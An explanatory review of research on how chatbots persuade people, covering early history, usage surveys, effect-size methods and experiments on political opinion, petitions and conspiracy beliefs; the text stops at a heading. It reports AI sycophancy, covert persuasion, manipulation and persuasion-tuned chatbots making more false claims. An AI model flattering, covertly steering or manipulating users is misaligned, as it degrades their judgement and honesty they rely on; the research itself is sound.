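# How chatbots influence attitudes and behaviour over long use

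## What counts as influence by a chatbot, and how is it measured?

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Nearly all chatbots in use today, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which learn to produce replies by training on large amounts of text. They answer customers, explain symptoms, give advice on quarrels and keep people company, and in doing so they can change what a person believes, wants or does. Researchers have studied this influence mostly through single conversations, in which a chatbot openly argues for a position and participants report their views before and after. Fewer trials follow people through days, weeks or months of use, though these better reflect how people actually use chatbots.

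### Before language models

The worry long predates today's chatbots. In 1966, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA picked out keywords in what the user typed, rearranged the sentence by fixed rules and returned it as a question. If a user complained about their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. Weizenbaum still saw people confide in it. He later recalled that his secretary, who had seen him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it.

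At Stanford University in the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues ran experiments on how people treat computers. In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different computer did, a courtesy that makes sense only towards a person. Nass and colleagues summarised their general finding as "computers are social actors". In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Nass found that people thought better of a computer that praised them, even when they knew that the praise had nothing to do with the quality of their work.

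Fogg went on to name the field of persuasive technology. His book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) dealt with interactive systems designed to change attitudes or behaviour. He excluded coercion, deception and side effects that designers had not planned, but much of the present concern about chatbots is about these excluded forms of influence.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

*ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. The number of separate people may be lower because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out.

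Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half used chatbots. Some 24% used them every day (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*), and 4% used them almost constantly. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 42% of adults used a chatbot to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news, 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among employed adults, 38% used one for tasks at work.

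Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. The participants came from an online panel and were unusually comfortable with technology; 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. The survey is therefore a better guide to how people use chatbots than to how many people use them. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions. Between 63% and 70% of all respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, and 38% did on personal relationships. On most topics, respondents trusted chatbots less than experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than social media and traditional news.

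ChatGPT requests have been shifting from finished work towards advice. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while writing has dropped from 34% to 21% since July 2024 and coding help makes up 4.6%, according to OpenAI's own data (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). About one message in five is a request for information (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). The work-related share of requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). All these figures are for individual plans. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts, so it probably understates business and technical use.

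The shift matters because a recommendation about a diet or a job offer is meant to affect a choice, while a drafted invoice doesn't change most people's opinions. Political topics arise rarely, but chatbots have opportunities to influence people on many other subjects. These opportunities also grow with use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

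### How a language model produces a reply

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. There are two ways to change the reply. An operator can change the input text, usually through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation that the user normally does not see. A few sentences in a system prompt can make the same model argue for a carbon tax with one user and against it with another. Memory also changes the input text, because the software adds notes or passages from the user's earlier conversations. A developer can also change the model itself through post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves. In a common form of post-training,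 people compare candidate replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Most researchers use "persuasion" to mean changing someone's attitude or behaviour through communication, whether by fair means or not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely by Google DeepMind researchers, separates rational persuasion from manipulation. Both involve outputs likely to shape, reinforce or change a person's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion uses "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation,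 but playing on someone's fear or guilt can also be manipulative, even without false statements.

This definition differs from a well-known philosophical one by Daniel Susser and colleagues, which requires manipulation to be intentional and covert. El-Sayed and colleagues ask instead what an output is likely to do and by what means. Their definition suits machines because nobody has to settle whether a program can intend anything before calling its output manipulative. However, applying the label requires evidence about effects, and that evidence is often missing.

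El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm caused by the process of influence from harm caused by its outcome. Manipulation causes process harm whenever it works, because it weakens a person's control over their own judgement, even if they end up better off. Rational persuasion avoids process harm but can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, sound arguments for counting calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and push another, who is already underweight, towards illness. Persuasion can also be welcome, as when people sign up for coaching because they want someone to talk them into exercise.

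The distinction is hard to apply in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. A chatbot's reply can mix the two just as easily. Experiments face the same difficulty. A trial may show that a conversation moved people's views by five points without showing how. To find out whether good reasons caused the change, a researcher has to read the transcripts and check the claims.

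Persuasion is overt when the user can see that the chatbot is arguing for something, and covert when the chatbot works its argument into conversations about other things without telling the user. Covert persuasion does not automatically meet the definition of manipulation above, since the individual claims may all be true, but users cannot take an aim into account if they don't know it exists. Long use makes covert persuasion easier. El-Sayed and colleagues note that prolonged interaction allows persuasion in small and sometimes unnoticeable increments, that a system can adjust its approach to each answer, and that no human reviews most of the exchanges.

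### Where the influence comes from

Some influence comes from an operator's instructions. A shop can write a system prompt that favours its own brand, and a political campaign can write one that favours its candidate. It is then fairly clear who is responsible, and the prompt is fairly clear evidence if anyone outside the organisation can obtain it.

Other influence is a by-product of training for something else. The main example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so training on their preferences can make a model more agreeable even if the developer didn't intend it. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work by Jerry Wei and colleagues, who found that larger models agreed with users more, on arithmetic as well as politics. The trials on therapy and personal advice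 address how much this changes users in practice.

A model can also have a slant that nobody intended. If its training text treats one side of a dispute as normal and the other as odd, its summaries may do the same for every user who asks. An unintended slant can look exactly like a deliberate one in the model's replies, so telling them apart requires documents about how the developer trained and instructed the model.

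The origin of the influence affects what a study can detect. An instruction or a slant pushes most users the same way, so it changes the group's average. Sycophancy pushes each user further in the direction they already leaned. Suppose half of a group starts at 30 on a 100-point scale and the other half at 70, and weeks of agreeable conversation move them to 25 and 75. Everybody has changed, but the average is still 50, so a researcher who looks only at averages would report no effect.

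### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

An attitude is how favourably a person judges something, an intention is what they plan to do, and behaviour is what they do. Researchers usually measure attitudes and intentions by asking questions, because that is easy. Behaviour is harder to measure because it requires evidence of what people did, such as a donation of real money, a purchase, a signed petition or a record of who voted.

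A change in one need not carry through to the next. Someone may come away from a conversation convinced that eating less meat is right, and plan to do it, and then go on eating what the rest of the household cooks. Habit, cost and other people all stand between the plan and the act. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran put a number on the gap in 2006, when they pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. An average change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention went with a change of only 0.36 in behaviour. (The unit is explained below.)

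Behaviour can also change without a change in opinion. A shopping assistant that lists one product first may sell more of it to customers who think no better of it than before. Studies that ask only about opinions would miss this effect, and those that count only sales would miss changes of opinion that customers have not yet had occasion to act on.

### Measuring an effect

Comparing heavy chatbot users with other people is a poor test of influence. If heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to chatbots because they were lonely. Researchers can remove this ambiguity with a randomised trial, in which they assign people by chance to use a chatbot in a certain way or to a control group that does something else. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways the researchers did not measure, so a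 later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the assignment.

Studies report results in several units. When the outcome is a share of people, the natural unit is the percentage point. A rise from 40% to 44% in support for a policy is 4 percentage points, although it is also a 10% increase. When the outcome is a score, studies report points on the scale, which are harder to compare because one team may use a scale from 0 to 100 and another a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers can compare these results by converting them to standard deviations (SDs), where one SD is the typical spread of answers in a group.

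If the treated group's mean on a 0 to 100 scale rises from 50 to 55 while the control group's stays at 50, the effect is 5 points. With a standard deviation (SD) of 25, that is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group now scores higher than about 58% of the control group, up from 50% without the treatment. On a question where people differed less and the SD was 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 SD. Neither measure shows how many people changed their answers, because the average is the same whether everyone shifts by 5 points or one person in ten shifts by 50.

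Detecting small effects requires large trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance, each of two equal groups needs roughly 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations (SD). That is 400 people per group for an effect of 0.2 SD and 6,400 for one of 0.05 SD. A null result from a trial with a few hundred participants therefore does not rule out an effect that would matter across a billion users.

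In long trials, some participants stop using the chatbot, and others never raise the subject on which it was meant to influence them. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a chatbot with a hidden slant on one topic. Only 400 discuss the topic, and their views shift by 5 points while everyone else's stay the same. The intention-to-treat effect, which is the average over everyone assigned, is 2 points. Dropping the other 600 from the analysis would give a larger number but bias the comparison, since people who choose to bring up a topic probably differ from those who do not. The 2-point figure is the effect of deploying such a chatbot across a population, while the 5-point figure is its effect on the people who discuss the topic with it.

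Persistence is the share of an initial effect that remains at a later measurement. If an effect is 5 points on the last day of a trial and 2 points a month later, its persistence is 40%. Each figure must be the difference from a control group measured on the same date, because opinions also change with the news.

The size of any effect also depends on what the control group did. If its members talked to a chatbot about something unrelated, the difference between the groups measures the combined effect of the persuasive content and the conversation. If they received the same arguments in a static message (a text, video or advertisement that does not respond to its audience), the difference measures what the conversation added.

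## Does a conversation persuade more than an article, a video or an advertisement?

Two research teams have compared a chatbot conversation with a message written by the same language model. One found that the conversation shifted political opinions about 50% more than the message did, while the other found no clear difference. Other trials have compared chatbots with campaign videos, and two experiments published in 2026 measured people's behaviour as well as their opinions.

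### Conversation and written messages

The evidence for conversation comes from the largest set of experiments in the field, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The three experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The participants were 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated the statement again.

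In two of the experiments, some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by a further 2.9. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message was worth 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 more. Conversation therefore added about half to the effect of the message. (The article puts the gain for GPT-4o at 41%, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.)

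Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversations with GPT-4 did not clearly persuade people more than a single generic message. They ran two experiments in May 2024 with 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and the other about politics in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against the participants' existing views. Some participants read either the generic message or one tailored to their background and politics. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly, or a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. Most of these treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points relative to a control group whose message or conversation was about board games. Tailoring did not clearly beat the generic message either, and the motivational interview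 was often the weakest of the four treatments.

Sample size could explain part of the conflict. Argyle and colleagues had only about 310 people for each treatment in each experiment. They calculated that this was enough to detect differences of 1.5 to 2 points, so they should have detected an extra 2.9 points. But conversation may multiply the effect of a message instead of adding a fixed amount. If it increases the effect by half, an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would grow by only 1.3 to 2 points, which the experiments could easily have missed. Even so, the results did not favour conversation, and written messages did better in some comparisons.

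The topics also differed. Immigration and classroom politics divide Americans sharply, while a list of 707 issues must include many on which people have weaker views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) showed how much the topic can matter. They had chatbots argue for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among people without extreme views on the measure, those who heard opposite sides ended up 22.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. The gap was 2.9 points when chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. But a difficult topic would shrink the effect of any message, so it does not by itself explain why conversation had no advantage.

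GPT-4 was also an older model. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, written messages from the even older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 moved support by about 2 to 4 points, even though the policies included a fairly uncontroversial smoking ban. This suggests that early models wrote weaker arguments whatever the topic. They may also have been worse at conversation, but this is a guess, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test GPT-4.

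Length is the most convincing explanation. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the treatments took a few minutes at most, and a check of the transcripts found much the same core arguments in every format, so the conversations added interaction but little new content. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots could say far more in nine minutes than fits into 200 words, but a longer article could have carried the same material. Neither team gave people an article containing everything that a chatbot had told others in conversation, so the effect of the interaction itself remains unknown.

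### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models, their training and their instructions. A conversation typically had an effect of between 7 and 11 points, and the table shows how much each change added to that.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
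| A second model that selects the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model that selects the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, within the range of chance |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive when all the models had the same post-training. Among commercial models, which developers post-train in different ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although both are probably much larger. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o they tested differed by more than 3.2 points, and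 the only known difference between them was OpenAI's post-training.

The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the other person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move opinion furthest. This made a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a free model with 8 billion parameters, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Groups that could never build a leading model could therefore use the method, and they would not be bound by a large developer's safeguards.

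Each chatbot also received one of eight instructions on how to argue. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first listens at length.

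The advantage of facts does not hold for every model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested a similar instruction on newer chatbots. The instruction raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but reduced the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

Personalisation made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some chatbots the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, party and other details. No version increased persuasion by more than one point. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both studies, Argyle (2025) noted that Lin and colleagues also detected no gain from personalisation. These chatbots had only a few facts about a stranger. A chatbot that has talked with someone for months has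 much more information about them, and these experiments could not test whether that matters.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used another language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But most changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. This version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor. Selecting the most persuasive replies lowered the accuracy of open models by 2 points.

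The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with it. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

The false claims do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. A chatbot told to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. The result is still bad for users, because they were about as likely to accept the false claims as the true ones.

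In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, according to Argyle. Checking individual claims does not catch every misleading argument, because "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior author of both studies, pointed out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

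### Chatbots and campaign videos

In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video, a format that political campaigns already use. The 5,198 participants talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video both argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In the video, a teacher described students who could not afford college. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a human.

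The second experiment, with 5,267 people, used a newer Claude model and campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the advertisements won over about the same share of people, but the advertisements did slightly better on a finer five-point scale.

By August 2025 the result had changed. Chen, Kalla and Le tested four newer chatbots on 12,988 people. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. (These figures are shares of people, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured points on a scale.) On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from the 2025 experiments. After they adjusted it for differences between the participants, that estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the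 chatbots. The only direct evidence in these experiments that chatbots beat advertisements therefore comes from the comparison with the immigration video.

In November 2025 the same researchers tested another set of models on 6,157 people, this time without a video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

Better models are only one possible reason for the improvement. The newer chatbots also wrote much more, with a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025, compared with 258 and 281 in the earlier experiments. The instructions had changed as well. The earlier ones drew heavily on training material for canvassers, which emphasises listening and building rapport, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that deep canvassing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade.

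### The cost of persuading a voter

In a survey, participants have to watch the video or talk to the chatbot. A campaign first has to get people's attention, and Chen and colleagues tried to include that cost in their 2025 paper. They assumed that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, based on a follow-up survey about a month later, so that 20 conversations produce one additional supporter. They then recruited people in three ways:

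- Advertisements on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter.
- Similar advertisements that offered people $1 to talk brought the cost down to $53 per persuaded voter.
- Recruitment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, cost $48 per persuaded voter.

For video, Chen and colleagues assumed that a YouTube advertisement has only 1% of the effect it has in a survey. At that rate, one view in 2,000 persuades a voter, which costs $100 at $50 per 1,000 views. Chatbots look cheaper, but the result depends almost entirely on the 1%, which was the lowest of 12 experts' estimates. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of video to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues made no such reduction for chatbots, although people who talk to one outside a survey may be less attentive or harder to persuade. The estimate is therefore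 weak evidence that chatbots are the cheaper option.

Few people accepted the invitation to talk. About 8,250 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. Campaigns can buy millions of video views far more easily. However, a company that wanted to influence people who already use its chatbot would pay nothing to recruit them.

### Voters in three elections

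Attitudes to well-known politicians are harder to change than views on policy. Lin and colleagues tested this with about 2,300 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,500 before Canada's 2025 federal election and 2,100 before Poland's 2025 presidential election. Each participant talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

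Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. Those who had talked to chatbots supporting opposing candidates ended up 2.9 points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. These figures compare two chatbots with each other, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared a chatbot with a control group. If the opposing chatbots were equally effective, each moved people by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries.

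The chatbots mainly persuaded people who had opposed their candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes. The chatbots were less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts and evidence, with the gap between the two groups falling to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland.

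Rand told Scientific American that the US effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than one would expect from video or campaign advertisements. This comparison is indirect, because Lin and colleagues did not show anyone an advertisement and relied on earlier experiments for its likely effect. Chen and colleagues object that those experiments had different participants and settings, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with chatbots.

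Voting intentions also changed. Canadians who had talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked to the chatbot supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. In the United States, the corresponding differences were 3.1 points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump. Talking to a chatbot that backed their own candidate also made US supporters say they were more likely to vote, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Participants gave these answers straight after the conversation, and the researchers did not check how they voted.

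### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. Across two experiments, 14,779 UK adults talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the treatment group, the chatbot asked people to support one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while the control group discussed a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

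The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effects on giving were smaller. In the first experiment, people could donate part of a bonus payment to the organisation, and the conversation raised the average gift by 8 pence, or about 5% of the bonus. When people chose between giving to this organisation and another charity, the conversation raised the share choosing the organisation by 11.3 points in the first experiment and 6.1 in the second. In a more tedious test, people clicked on a screen up to 100 times to raise money. The chatbot added 2.3 clicks on average, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition on child poverty.

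A conversation can therefore change behaviour, at least when the action is easy and people are already taking part in a paid survey. We still don't know whether it does so better than an article or a video, because nobody in these experiments received the same appeal in another format. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that the effects of conversation were similar or larger. The earlier experiments varied widely in their methods, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

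The experiments also tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight sets of instructions in the second. Neither differed reliably from zero. Correlations based on so few data points are very imprecise, so the experiments could have missed a moderate link. The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, so the people who signed may still have changed their minds.

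In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best instructions for increasing support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it, raising signing by 16.2 points. The best instruction for signing let the chatbot combine every technique, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act, and raised it by 23.7 points. All eight instructions worked, and their effects differed much less for signing than for opinions.

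One reason for the mismatch is that the chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already supported it and had not yet acted.

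## Why do people yield to a chatbot's arguments?

Researchers have tested three main explanations. A chatbot can give far more information in a few minutes than a person can. It can tailor that information to the reasons a particular person gives. People may also argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine. All three could be true at once, so most of the experiments remove one factor and measure how persuasive the chatbot still is.

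### Quantity and speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders, including some of the world's best debaters. Across four experiments, 6,923 people recruited online took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

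The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, as most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The "selected laypeople" were the top tenth or so of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

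| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The chatbots were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. For the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded the AI's average.

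After two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. In the sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point.

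Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages closed its gap with the coached debaters. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore tested a version that matched the debaters' approximate response time and message length. It tied with the coached debaters and lost to the unrestricted AI by 4.2 points. People talked with the slowed AI for just as many turns, so the unrestricted AI did not win by holding their attention for longer.

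Hackenburg and colleagues think the decisive factor is the number of factual claims, in line with the 2025 experiments on information density. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how understood they felt. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

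But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Going by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive individually, or the debaters persuaded people in some other way. The restriction also changed length and speed together, and nobody has tested which matters more. The humans were probably slower than they would be elsewhere because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

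In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The quantity of information is a less certain explanation for this result, because the experiment did not include a slowed AI. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that the facts that change opinions most are not necessarily the best at getting people to act. The fundraising AI gave information specifically about what a donation achieves. Participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on every other technique the researchers asked about, with the largest gap on helping them plan to act. These ratings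 may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) provides separate evidence that a large volume of information can persuade people. In its third experiment, OpenAI's o3 model persuaded people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders. It did so by giving people a lot of information without first working out what they didn't know. The same approach had failed in an earlier experiment against a simple program that was less forgiving than people: it needed specific facts and could penalise irrelevant ones.

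### Evidence that answers a person's own reasons

A chatbot can also choose its evidence to fit the person. The clearest test comes from research on conspiracy theories, where a believer's reasons may be too obscure for most opponents to answer. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with GPT-4 substantially reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers tried to find out why by changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

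The first experiment had 1,290 American participants. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The chatbot summarised the belief in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then talked with the chatbot, which argued against the belief, and rated the sentence again.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
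|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker. It could still say that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling in place of facts. In most of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. Its conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Part of the 3.8-point drop in belief may not be due to persuasion, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that talked about unrelated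 subjects such as cats and dogs.

The result is evidence against the idea that warmth explains most of the chatbot's effect. The chatbot without facts had about a third of the original's effect, though it built as much rapport, according to another model that rated the transcripts. The chatbot told only to inform was much less warm, but its effect was not measurably smaller. Similarly, in the contests with human persuaders, those who said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts were no more persuasive than those who had relied on facts. These findings don't cover the bonds that people form with companion chatbots over weeks, because the participants were talking to a stranger.

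Trust in AI mattered somewhat more. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra step on a seven-point scale of trust went with 2.1 more points of persuasion. People with fairly low trust still moved 10.7 points more than a control group. Trust therefore seems to strengthen the effect of the evidence but not to be necessary for it.

The brief version used half as many words and a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. This is consistent with the finding that more claims persuade more, provided each additional claim adds less than the one before. In the contests with humans, cutting the AI's claims by two-thirds reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If equal proportional cuts have equal effects, cutting them by one-third would reduce it by about 1.5 points. The conspiracy experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least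 6 or 7 points, so it would have missed a loss this small. For the same reason, it cannot rule out that warmth, neutrality or a friendly tone adds a few points.

In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, Costello and colleagues compared a single message with a full conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and 14.6 after the conversation. Allowing for the control group, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This suggests that back-and-forth adds fairly little to persuasion, at least for conspiracy theories. However, the message was more tailored than an ordinary article, because the model wrote it for one reader, who had just explained what they believed and why.

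Conspiracy theories are also easier to challenge with evidence than some other views, because they make factual claims that can be wrong. A view about whether taxes are too high rests partly on values, so there may be no fact that settles it.

### Less arguing back

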